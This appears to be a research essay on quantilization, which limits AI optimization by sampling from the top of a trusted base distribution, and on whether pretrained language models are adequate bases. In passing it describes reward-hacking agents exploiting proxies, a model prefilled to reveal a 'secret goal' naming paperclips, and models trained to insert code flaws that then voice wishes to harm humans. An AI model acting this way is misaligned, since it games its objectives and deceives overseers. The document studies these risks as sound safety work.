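# Pretrained language models and careful human policies as base distributions for quantilization

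## Quantilization and the base distribution it relies on

Quantilization is a proposed method for limiting how hard an AI system optimizes. A conventional optimizer looks for the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions, called the base distribution, which its designers have some reason to trust. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the better-scoring part of the base. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. MIRI announced the paper in 2015, and it appears in the 2016 workshop papers of AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

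Quantilization is attractive because of a proof that a quantilizer does, on average, at most a fixed multiple of the harm its base distribution would do. The proof doesn't establish how harmful the base distribution is. Taylor had in mind a base that copies people, and the closest existing thing is a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained as an assistant. Such models predict documents very well, but how much of Taylor's guarantee holds in practice depends on whether they are also an adequate stand-in for a careful person doing a task.

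### Why maximizing an imperfect score is risky

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the system ranks actions by a proxy utility, which is an incomplete score. A hidden cost is harm that an action causes but the proxy utility does not measure. Taylor's example is a system tasked with making money on the stock market, whose utility function has no term for market crashes. Most recorded cases are less serious. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists a boat-racing agent that circled endlessly to hit one boost instead of finishing the race, and simulated walkers that grew large legs and fell over because a long fall counted as speed.

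A proxy can match the goal well on ordinary actions and still fail on the highest-scoring ones, because a maximizer selects for errors in the proxy as well as for true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the proxy score as the true goal plus a random error. The damage is slight when the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors have a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so raising the score further tends to make the outcome worse.

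Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved a starker version in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their finite model, human values and the proxy both range from 0 to 1. If humans rate no state of the world as perfect, a proxy that misjudges a single state can be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization drives human value to its minimum. In their example, a railway junction has four switch settings, and the proxy agrees with the operators about three but gives the top score to the fourth, which causes a collision. In their continuous model, a catastrophic proxy can meet any accuracy requirement short of perfection. These results show that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the one in their continuous proof is not natural and that they cannot tell how often training would produce such a proxy. They name quantilizers as one possible way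 forward.

### The definition and the bound

Write B(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, U(a) for its proxy utility and c(a) for its hidden cost. The quantile q is a number above 0 and at most 1. To build a q-quantilizer, sort the actions by U, go down from the top until the actions passed have a total base probability of q, and discard the rest. Then sample from what remains in proportion to the base. The remaining slice has total probability q and has to add up to 1, so every action in it grows by the same factor:

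Q(a) = B(a)/q inside the top slice, and Q(a) = 0 below it.

If the cut falls in the middle of an action's probability, that action keeps only the part inside the slice. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best tenth of what the base distribution would do. At q = 1, a quantilizer is the same as the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions the base might take.

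The proof of the guarantee takes two steps. The definition caps every action at

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q,

because the two sides are equal inside the slice, the left side is zero below it, and an action on the boundary gets at most the full amount. Now multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions. As long as no hidden cost is negative, the inequality survives the multiplication, and the two sums are expected costs:

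E_Q[c] ≤ E_B[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designers don't need to know what the proxy left out.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the base's actions is catastrophic and that q = 0.01. The risk is then at most 1 in 1,000. For example, if the base has 100,000 equally likely actions and one is catastrophic, the quantilizer keeps the 1,000 that score best and picks one of them at random. The risk is 1 in 1,000 if the catastrophe is among them and zero if it isn't. A maximizer would be certain to choose the catastrophe if it scored highest. The quantilizer's bound rises as q falls, and at q = 0.00001 it reaches 1 and gives no protection.

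Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the best trade-off between proxy utility and worst-case hidden cost when designers know only that the base's expected hidden cost is at most k. If a rule gives some action a more than 1/q times its base probability B(a), the whole hidden cost might fall on that action, at k/B(a). The base's expected cost would then be exactly k, but the rule's would exceed k/q. So any rule whose worst case is at most k/q must, like the quantilizer, give no action more than 1/q times its base probability. Under that cap, quantilizing yields the most proxy utility because it assigns the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

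For the same reason, the natural compromise of adding a bonus for human-likeness to the score and maximizing the sum also fails. Carey points out that this rule still selects a single action. When actions form a continuum, any single action has base probability zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

### Drawing n samples and keeping the best

An exact quantilizer would have to rank every possible action. Best-of-n is an approximation that takes less computation. It draws n samples from the base and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived its exact probabilities for the case where no two actions tie. If F is the base probability of drawing an action that scores no higher than action a, and F⁻ is the base probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower, then best-of-n returns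 a with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. This is at most n × B(a), where B(a) is the base probability of a, because best-of-n can return a only if a appears among the n draws. Best-of-n therefore has the quantilizer's guarantee with n in place of 1/q.

Best-of-n sampling scores somewhat lower than a quantilizer with the same worst-case bound. Best-of-100 sampling and a 0.01-quantilizer can each make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. With best-of-100 sampling, all the samples miss the top 1% of the base distribution about 37% of the time, and the best one is on average at the 99.0th percentile. The 0.01-quantilizer averages the 99.5th percentile.

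LessWrong's entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, presents the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. This is out of date for the sampling step, because anyone with a language model and a scoring function can run best-of-n in a few lines of code. A trustworthy base distribution is still hard to build.

### Distance from the base

Research on language models usually measures how far an optimized policy Q departs from a base B by KL divergence, the average of log(Q(a)/B(a)) over actions a drawn from Q. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. For a q-quantilizer, Q(a)/B(a) never exceeds 1/q, so the divergence is at most log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats or 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence for best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats at n = 100.

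For safety, the relevant divergence is that of the optimized policy from the base, because it grows when the policy favours actions that the base would hardly ever take. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, also bounds the reverse divergence of best-of-n, which averages over actions drawn from the base. That bound is n − 1 − log n, or about 94 nats at n = 100. For a quantilizer with q below 1, the reverse divergence is infinite because the base sometimes takes actions that the quantilizer never takes.

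Even in that direction, a small KL divergence does not restore the quantilizer's guarantee, because it limits only an average, while the 1/q cap limits every action. In the earlier example, the base has a catastrophe rate of 1 in 100,000. A policy that causes the catastrophe 45% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base diverges from it by about 4.5 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer diverges by more, 4.6 nats, but its risk of catastrophe is at most 0.1%.

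### What the guarantee assumes

The multiplication step in the proof requires that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but must never underrate one. Carey worked out what happens when this condition fails. In Carey's setup, an action's true performance is its proxy utility plus an unseen remainder, which can be a harm or a benefit, and the base distribution comes from human demonstrations. The demonstrations count as adequate if the remainder averages at least −k over them. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in their behaviour.

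Quantilization gives the best guarantee if the remainder has a ceiling, which limits unseen benefits but not unseen harms. How strict it should be depends on the proxy utilities. With a ceiling of zero, proxy utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base, and k = 0.005, guaranteed performance is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. This equals 0.495 for pure imitation (q = 1), 0.90 for q = 0.1, and 0.495 again for q = 0.01. Any smaller q gives a worse guarantee than copying the demonstrator.

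If the remainder instead has a lower bound, the designer does best either to maximize outright and accept the worst hidden harm or to imitate the base, depending on which guarantee is higher, rather than choose something in between. If the remainder has neither a lower nor an upper bound, only imitation offers any guarantee, because a quantilizer performs some of the base's actions less often, and the large unseen benefits of those actions may have been making up for large unseen harms from others. Taylor conceded a version of this problem. According to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

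Carey also tried the three strategies on modified versions of two control tasks and a pinball game, with human play as the base. Reinforcement-learning agents that maximized the proxy exploited it in all three. In Hopper, where the proxy rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, the 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the abstract claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines. Video Pinball was also the only one of the three tasks for which the theory offered a guarantee. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the theorem concerns an exact distribution, whereas Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited set of recordings, 380 for pinball.

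A second assumption is that the base's expected harm is already small. A factor of 100 turns a risk of 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 1,000, which some designers might accept, but it turns a risk of 1 in 500 into 1 in 5. The choice of what to treat as one action also matters, since Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 1/8, a harmful pair of choices can become 64 times as likely as under the base, whereas quantilizing the pair as a single action limits the factor to 8. Over ten separate decisions, the factor can reach about a billion.

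The remaining assumption is that the system samples from the same distribution the designers vouched for. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe quantilizing as a way to trust a class of actions without trusting each one in it, and ask where such a trusted distribution would come from. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor suggests a set of actions "weighted by how likely a human is to perform them". The bound is not very useful unless that human is careful. Here, "trusted policy" means the careful human behaviour that designers would vouch for as a base distribution.

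Nobody can write the trusted policy down as a list of probabilities, so a system has to learn it from examples. Base models look promising for this because they assign a probability to any piece of text, take little compute to sample from, and have learned from a huge amount of human writing. Given a description of a task, a base model will often continue with something a competent person might have done. But it has learned to predict how documents continue, and those documents include fiction and the work of unusual authors. Any learned base also has errors, and if those errors add harmful actions, a quantilizer can make those actions up to 1/q times as likely as they are under the learned base.

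## What a text predictor predicts instead of a careful human's action

A quantilizer needs the probability that a careful human would take each possible action in the current situation. A base model instead gives the probability that each possible piece of text comes next in a document. The two often match, but they can also differ completely. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. A person who received that request would write a poem or decline. The model produced a closing quotation mark and several lines of settings from a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that mixes code and text, as though the request were a string stored in such a file. Claude Opus 4.6 has had assistant training, but in the researchers' experience such models continue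 text outside a chat much as base models do. The notebook settings were a reasonable guess about how a document might continue, but they did not fulfil the request.

### A mixture of possible authors

Language models learn from the writing of a great many people, so what they imitate is a group. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe the ideal result of such training as a mixture, in which each contributor's answer counts in proportion to the chance that the contributor would have been the one facing that input. The same idea extends from contributors to whole kinds of document. Let x be the prompt, y a continuation, and h a hypothesis about the source, meaning who is writing, in what genre and for what purpose. An ideal text predictor then gives y the probability

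P(y | x) = Σ P(h | x) × P(y | x, h),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The weight on each one follows Bayes' rule:

P(h | x) ∝ P(h) × P(x | h).

A source therefore gets a large weight if it is common in the training data, likely to produce this prompt, or both. Training rewards predictions that match the weighted sum, but nobody programs the sum into the network, and a real model matches it only approximately.

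Suppose the prompt is "The alarm on pump 3 went off at 2 a.m., and the night operator was alone." Maintenance reports might be 20 times as common in the training data as thrillers, but a thriller might be 50 times as likely to contain that sentence, since reports rarely mention that anyone was alone. The odds are then 50 to 20 in favour of a thriller, so about 71% of the model's probability goes to thriller continuations. If the designers delete "and the night operator was alone", most of the probability may move back to reports, even though the situation and the right action are the same.

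This mixture probably includes the careful operator whom the designers would trust. A good prompt shifts weight toward that operator and away from everyone else who might have written the same words. The other sources can make the model behave less carefully in at least three ways.

### Stories need trouble

Marks and colleagues include a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In the story, Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months. At the end, David puts his own ambitions first and gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance of getting the job.

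This is a very good prediction. The narrator has told the reader something Linda doesn't know, which happens far more often in fiction than in office correspondence, and a secret of that kind usually leads to a betrayal or a confession. A careful David would have told Linda that he was applying too and suggested that she ask somebody else, but that would make a weak plot. If designers used the model's continuations as a base distribution for what David should do, they would be sampling from what authors make characters like David do.

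The features that make a real situation dangerous, such as high stakes, conflicting loyalties, and a person deciding alone, also make a text read like fiction. The base distribution could therefore differ most from the trusted policy on the tasks where designers most need it to be careful. This is a reason for concern, though the size of the effect depends on the model and the prompt.

Picking a decent character doesn't fully solve the problem, because a character's conduct also depends on what the author plans for the story. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which an AI assistant is sincerely helpful until the plot corrupts it, as happens to the main character of the television series *Breaking Bad*. Examining the assistant's psychology at the start of the story would not reveal that this will happen.

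A text predictor can also pick up motives from stories. The same researchers asked Claude Opus 4, a model with assistant training, what made it different from other assistants. They wrote the beginning of its private reasoning for it, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in discussions of AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that assistant training encouraged this goal. More likely, the model was completing a familiar kind of text about a scheming AI.

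### Unusual authors, and prompts as quantilizers

The obvious, though imperfect, remedy is to describe the desired person in the prompt. Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes a prompt that tells the model it is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and that its description of how it plans to do so follows. Jermyn notes that people who are not good may think they are, and their plans would fit the prompt equally well.

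The plan might also be mediocre, since most good people are not experts. Jermyn therefore considers changing "good" to "good and extremely capable", which shifts the mixture's weight toward unusual writers. Jermyn imagines a continuation in which the model plays a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. The biologist means well and fits the prompt, but the designers based their trust on experience with ordinary careful people, who are rarely able to do that much damage by accident.

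In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat this ability to predict unusual people as an advantage of prediction over imitation. They see no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it copies. But a predictor can produce work that no person in its training data could have produced, because the prompt may describe circumstances in which someone capable of it would exist. The same ability is a problem for a quantilizer, because nobody has observed how those people behave.

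Carey wrote in a forum comment that one can regard language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers because they generate human-like text, but that their guarantees are very weak because q is as small as the probability that a human would have written the prompt.

Prompting an ideal text predictor is a form of quantilization. Suppose the base distribution is all human documents, a document scores 1 if it begins with the prompt x and 0 otherwise, and q is P(x), the share of documents that begin with x. The top fraction q then consists of exactly the documents that begin with x, and sampling from it is the same as asking the predictor to continue x. Prompting can therefore make a document up to 1/P(x) times as likely as it was among all human documents. If each word of a 20-word prompt has a 1 in 10 chance of following the words before it, P(x) is 10⁻²⁰. The bound on harm is then 10²⁰ times the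 rate of harm in human writing, which is too high to be useful for any realistic rate.

A prompt can be harmless even when the bound is useless. The first 20 words of a soup recipe are just as improbable, and what follows is the rest of the recipe. But Carey's remark means that designers can't conclude that a prompted model is nearly harmless just because most human writing is harmless. They have to show that the text following their particular prompt is safe. If they then quantilize the continuations, the expected harm can grow by a factor of up to 1/q.

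Conditioning on a measured score avoids the tiny value of q. One commenter under Jermyn's post considered a model trained on records that include rewards, such as human games of *Breakout* with their scores. Sampling play whose reward is in the top 5% of those observed is quantilization with q = 0.05, and the designers can inspect the games that make up the base. Hubinger and colleagues say that decision transformers, which predict a reward and then the behaviour that earns it, can be used this way. They warn that a careless user can also request a reward far above any in the data. No recorded behaviour would support the resulting prediction.

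### Results without the work

Documents usually record how things turned out, but a person deciding what to do doesn't know the outcome yet. If a prompt describes an experiment on 40 mice and ends with the heading "Results", a base model will continue with something like "Tumour volume fell by 38% in the treated group". A careful researcher at the same point would run the experiment.

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what they saw, but a model has to predict it. News stories pose the same difficulty, as does prose that someone revised for days but the model must predict in one pass. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could start with 101 and 103 and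 multiply them, but a model given "10403" must find the factors. For large primes, no known method of doing this is practical on ordinary computers.

Unlike a careful researcher, a weak predictor invents a plausible result. Its text may also report that somebody checked the instruments, because published papers report such things, and a proxy utility that scores the text could reward the report of a check that never took place. A strong predictor may get the result right without any experiment. That is useful, but no careful human does this, and the human record gives no indication of what else the predictor might do.

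A model may make human-looking mistakes without having human limits. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which errors that person will make, and who can perform those errors without being prone to them.

Commenters objected that the argument is about the training task, while the title makes a claim about the models themselves. Knowing the lowest possible prediction error also tells us little about the error a particular network will reach. In the discussion, Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that the training objective continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human ability. Whether models surpass the people they learn from is then an empirical question, which can be tested cleanly in chess.

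In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the move lists of human chess games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500, but only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable continuation. This happens because a low temperature works like a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their blunders split the vote and the sensible move wins. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data.

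Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal model sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, cannot beat its best teacher if every teacher is equally likely to face every input, because its expected score is then the average of theirs. This is reassuring for quantilization, which starts from unmodified samples. Designers who lower the temperature change the base distribution before they quantilize. Suppose the model's most likely move has a 40% chance at each of 40 turns. A temperature near zero makes that exact series of moves about 8 × 10¹⁵ times as likely as it was at a temperature of 1.

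The reassurance weakens when people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues show that, with no change of temperature, a mixture of two experts can outscore both only if each tends to be the more likely source on the inputs where they are the better one. A lawyer comments on law more often than a cryptographer does, so the mixture gives the lawyer more weight on legal questions. This kind of mixture has a wider range than any human, but on any single question it is still no better than the best available human.

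Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can outperform every simulated expert on a single question. They test models in a synthetic world of fictional facts, using questions that take two facts to answer when no expert knows both. A model that has learned to chain facts together can still answer them.

This matters for the guarantee because careful people cause few catastrophes for two reasons. They try not to, and most of them couldn't anyway because the necessary knowledge is spread among many specialists. A predictor that combines the specialists' knowledge could reproduce the good intentions and still remove the second protection. The low rate of harm that designers observed in people would then no longer be a fair estimate of the rate in the base distribution.

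### Jermyn's argument against quantilizing a generative model

If prompts already make a model imitate unusual authors, quantilizing its outputs pushes further in the same direction. Jermyn develops this into a general argument against combining prompting with quantilization. The quantilizer is best-of-n sampling from a prompted model, with n = 1/q. With a single sample, it does what a random good person would do. Such people hardly ever take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, so the quantilizer is very unlikely to do either.

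With many samples, the best one may come from the same biologist on the best day of their life, or from a more gifted biologist than any now living. It may also come from a deceptive AI posing as a good human biologist, since internet text describes those too. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. The method also takes a lot of computing power. Each doubling of the number of samples adds at most one bit of selection, so a thousand samples give at most about ten bits, and Jermyn suspects that using the same computing power for a larger model would help more.

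The argument is right that the guarantee weakens as q falls, but it is less secure as a claim about actual harm. If the score is unrelated to the hidden cost, choosing from the top-scoring 1% of plans makes the quantilizer more useful and no more harmful. Jermyn's argument therefore requires high scores to be correlated with dangerous sources. That correlation is plausible when the score measures impressive results, because the most capable sources in the author mixture produce those most often, and some of these sources are people or machines that nobody has vetted. It is much less plausible when the score measures, say, whether a summary includes every figure in a report.

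A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, not to make generative models safer. The commenter limited this claim to cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The comparison with non-generative systems is the right one for Taylor's proposal, which offered an alternative to maximizing. A quantilizer with a tolerable base is a large improvement over an unrestricted optimizer, even if it is somewhat riskier than a single sample from that base.

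The same commenter expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter fairly little, and worried more that the training distribution might be unsafe to begin with. The commenter's defense of quantilization against Jermyn's objection therefore assumes a good base distribution, which a text predictor may not provide.

Another commenter suggested reaching high ability gradually. Designers would ask only for fairly good research and train the model on its own output, letting the standard for "fairly good" rise over time. Jermyn granted that gradual progress might avoid a sudden switch from human characters to machine ones, but was not much reassured, because a continuous path could also lead from an ordinary human to a very dangerous model.

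### Where the spread comes from

All of this assumes that the base offers a range of actions to choose from, which a predictor that was too accurate about its human would not do. In March 2019 *Alignment Newsletter #48*, a digest of safety research by Rohin Shah, summarized Taylor's and Carey's work, and a reader asked Shah where the base distribution was supposed to come from. If machine learning became really good at predicting a person, it would presumably predict with near certainty that the person will do X. If it was not that good, any departure from X would reflect the algorithm more than the person.

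Suppose the predictor gives X a probability of 99.9%. The alternatives make up at most a tenth of the top 1% that a 0.01-quantilizer samples from, so the quantilizer chooses X at least 90% of the time. Any gain over imitation comes from the remaining 0.1%, where things a human might really do are hard to tell apart from the predictor's mistakes.

The thread's tentative answer was that people often miss a plan because it didn't occur to them, rather than because they considered and rejected it. A designer could therefore collect predictions of what a person would choose if the options were in another order, the room were slightly warmer, or the person had just thought of some random words. This method can fail, since changing the room's temperature is a poor way to generate advice on whether to wear a jacket. Another participant proposed using no human model and giving more weight to actions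 that would affect the world less.

Language models seem to escape the reader's problem, because they usually offer plenty of variety. But much of that variety may come from uncertainty about the author. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, splits exactly into two parts:

H(y | x) = (average over h of H(y | x, h)) + I(y ; h | x).

The average on the right is the variety that would remain if the context identified the writer. If a careful engineer might equally well close a valve or call a supervisor, that choice adds to the average. The last term, the mutual information between continuation and source, is the extra variety that comes from uncertainty about who is writing, such as the difference between what an engineer and a novelist would write when the context fits both.

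Taylor's argument makes sense for the engineer's two options, since a careful person might have taken either, but it doesn't carry over to the choice between engineer and novelist. A quantilizer can't distinguish variation in what one author might write from variation in who the author is, so when it selects continuations it also selects authors. If a fraction s of one author's continuations falls in the top fraction q, that author's weight is multiplied by s/q. An author with 1% of the weight could in principle supply all of a 0.01-quantilizer's output.

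More context helps a text predictor narrow down who the author is, but eventually leaves a quantilizer much less variety to select from. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read someone's entire social media history and can give a 20% probability to the next nonsense word that person will make up. Such a predictor would hardly ever mistake an engineer for a novelist, but its predictions would fall on far fewer options. Varying the starting conditions could restore some variety, but rewording the situation for a text predictor also changes the evidence about who is writing.

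A pretrained model gives some probability to text that no human would write. Hubinger and colleagues trace this to the direction of the KL divergence that pretraining minimizes. It penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things people write, but penalizes giving probability to things nobody would write only indirectly, because that takes probability away from real text. A model that puts 1% of its probability on text no human would produce, and is otherwise perfect, has a divergence of only about 0.01 nats in this direction. A quantilizer needs protection in the other direction, against actions that are more likely under the learned base than under the trusted policy.

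### The case for trusting the characters

The sources in the mixture are still mostly human. Marks and colleagues argue that base models learn to simulate recognizable characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and accounts of AI systems. They argue that assistant training mainly selects and refines one of these personas. If that is right, designers can judge a base model's likely behaviour using the same ordinary knowledge of people that they use to judge a colleague.

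A prompt can also influence which character appears. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that turned a base model into a rough assistant without further training. It placed 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most probable continuation. Nobody had to list the ways of being helpful, because the model had already learned what sort of character talks like that.

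Traits are also correlated. Training an assistant to slip security flaws into code that users request can make it say, in unrelated conversations, that it wants to harm humans. On the persona account, this happens because a person who would sabotage code is more likely to want to harm people. The same training does not have this broad effect when the user openly asks for flawed code, since complying with that request is not evidence of malice. By the same reasoning, a prompt that shows someone double-checking their figures should raise the probability that they are careful about other things too, including some that the designers forgot to mention.

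Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. This direction exists in base models before any assistant training, and there it appears to represent helpful, professional kinds of human. Base models may therefore have a fairly distinct representation of the careful professional whom a quantilizer needs.

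Base models may even have an advantage over finished assistants here. In one experiment, researchers wrote a user message that promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, then had the model continue the message at the point where the user reports the result. One task was harmless and the other was repugnant, such as planning to poison a city's water. In the published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability of 88% to the side that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other, so the assistant's preferences had affected its prediction of the user's words. Across 50 versions, its base model typically gave each side a probability near 50%. On this test, at least, the base model showed no preference of its own that could distort the characters it simulates.

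Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A model can play chatbots and video-game characters as well as people, and it may be unable to play a competent person competently. They mention assistants that say 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake a careful accountant would be unlikely to make. They explain this as the model trying and failing to play a human-like character. That explanation is reasonable, but a quantilizer that uses the model as its base distribution still samples the failed attempts.

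The persona account also describes only the character a model will probably play, whereas the bound on a quantilizer's hidden cost depends on everything the model might do, including its rarest continuations. Fourteen good conversations can make a helpful reply the most likely one without establishing whether a catastrophic reply has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

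## Calculating how much a mismatched base weakens the guarantee

A simple model shows how much those rare continuations matter. Suppose that a share 1 − ε of the base distribution follows the trusted policy and a small share ε comes from other authors, such as novelists, reckless experts and fictional machines. If H(a) is the probability that the careful human takes action a, and O(a) is its probability under the other authors, then

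B(a) = (1 − ε) H(a) + ε O(a).

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides a language model into well-behaved and ill-behaved sources of text. The values of ε and the rates of harm below are illustrations, not published estimates. The real ε would depend on the model, the prompt and how strictly designers define "careful".

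### The new bound

The original proof works for any base, so a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is still at most 1/q times that of its base. The mixture changes only the base's expected cost, which becomes a weighted average:

E_Q[c] ≤ [(1 − ε) E_H[c] + ε E_O[c]] / q.

Suppose the trusted policy causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 actions, and the other authors once in 10. With ε = 0.001, the base's rate is about 11 in 100,000. For any quantile, the bound is therefore about 11 times looser than for the trusted policy alone. Even with ε = 0.0001, the other authors would account for about half of the base's catastrophes.

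The share of the quantilizer's output that comes from the other authors depends on how well they score. It is largest when everything they produce outscores everything the careful human produces. They then take up ε of the top slice's total probability q, or all of it if ε is at least q, so their share of the output is at most min(1, ε/q).

For ε = 0.001 and the catastrophe rates above, the results are:

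| Quantile q | Largest share of output from other authors | Bound on catastrophe risk, trusted policy alone | Bound with the other authors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1% | 11% |

The other authors can supply nearly all of the output once ε approaches q, which is roughly where the mismatch begins to matter for moderate harms. For catastrophes, it matters at a smaller ε, because the trusted policy causes so few of them. At q = 0.1, the other authors supply at most 1% of the output, yet they can still account for most of the risk of catastrophe.

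Designers who know about the mixture can use Carey's performance guarantee to work out how to respond. In the earlier example, the guarantee was 1 − q/2 − k/q, and k, the limit on the base's average hidden harm, was 0.005. The best quantile is then 0.1, which guarantees 0.90. Now suppose the other authors' average hidden harm is 10, ten times the whole range of the proxy. At ε = 0.001, they raise k to about 0.015. The 0.1-quantilizer then guarantees only 0.80, and the best quantile is about 0.17, which guarantees 0.83. The quantile below which the guarantee is worse than for copying the base also rises, from 0.01 to 0.03. A less trustworthy base calls for milder optimization, but designers need to know ε to work out how much milder.

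### When the mixture is harmless

The other authors do damage only if their outputs both score well and cause harm. If a fraction s of their outputs falls in the top slice, they supply ε × s/q of what the quantilizer returns. With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.01, that share is 5% if half of their outputs fall in the top slice, and 0.1%, the same as their share of the base, if one in a hundred does. If none do, the quantilizer removes them and is safer in this respect than plain sampling.

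In the earlier example of the night-time pump alarm, most continuations from a thriller would fail a proxy that checks for a valve number, a pressure reading and a named supervisor. They might score higher than other continuations if the proxy instead rewarded a quick and decisive end to the emergency.

High-scoring text from another author can also be harmless. If the task is to summarize a report, a novelist's summary may be more readable than an engineer's and just as accurate. The harm that matters is the harm done by outputs that score high enough to be selected, which can differ greatly from the average for the other authors' text. That text might be harmless 99% of the time, but if the proxy happens to reward the remaining 1%, most of what is selected from it would be harmful.

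### Why training loss does not reveal the problem

Suppose, optimistically, that designers train an imitator only on text by the careful human, and that it ends up as the mixture above. Write KL(X‖Y) for the KL divergence of X from Y, an average of log-ratios. Since B(a) is never less than (1 − ε)H(a), the ratio H(a)/B(a) is never more than 1/(1 − ε), and so

KL(trusted‖base) ≤ −ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.001 nats for a whole document. Even if a tenth of the base came from other authors, the divergence would be at most 0.105 nats.

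The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is this divergence plus the unpredictability of the human's own writing. If a long document contains 2,000 nats of that unpredictability, the mixture raises the loss from 2,000 to 2,000.001. Designers can measure only this total. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the divergence itself cannot in general be estimated, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the process that produced the data.

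Ordinary estimation error can also be much larger than 0.001 nats. Chen and colleagues studied a simple class of sequence models with a single adjustable parameter. They proved that whatever method is used to choose a model from this class, the divergence will be at least L/(4n) with a probability of at least 25% for some data source in the class, where L is the length of each sequence and n is the number of training sequences. With 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), this bound is 0.025 nats, or 25 times the 0.001 nats contributed by the trace of other authors.

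Training barely penalizes this extra probability, as Hubinger and colleagues pointed out, but the penalty for assigning too little probability can be unlimited. Chen and colleagues give the example of a coin that rarely lands heads. If a short record of tosses contains only tails, the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero. Its divergence from the real coin is then infinite, since heads will eventually come up. A model that minimizes expected loss should therefore give some probability to actions it has not seen, and a quantilizer can exploit that probability.

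For a base model, the loss is even less informative. Its training data include the novelists and the reckless experts, so a model that reproduces them in the right proportions has made no error, and its loss would rise if it stopped predicting them.

Chen and colleagues argue that an average like the KL divergence misses the tail, where the model gives far too little probability to something in the data. They measure the tail with a coverage profile, the probability that an output drawn from the data distribution is at least N times more likely under that distribution than under the model. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage better predicted whether at least one of N samples would be correct.

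Coverage matters for usefulness, because a quantilizer can't select a good action that its base almost never produces. For safety, designers need the same statistic with the two distributions exchanged, which is the probability that an output of the base is at least N times as likely under the base as under the trusted policy. The mixture with ε = 0.001 covers the trusted policy perfectly at N = 2, because no action is more than about 1.001 times as likely under the trusted policy as under the base. But if the other authors do only things the careful human would never do, the exchanged statistic is 0.001 for every N.

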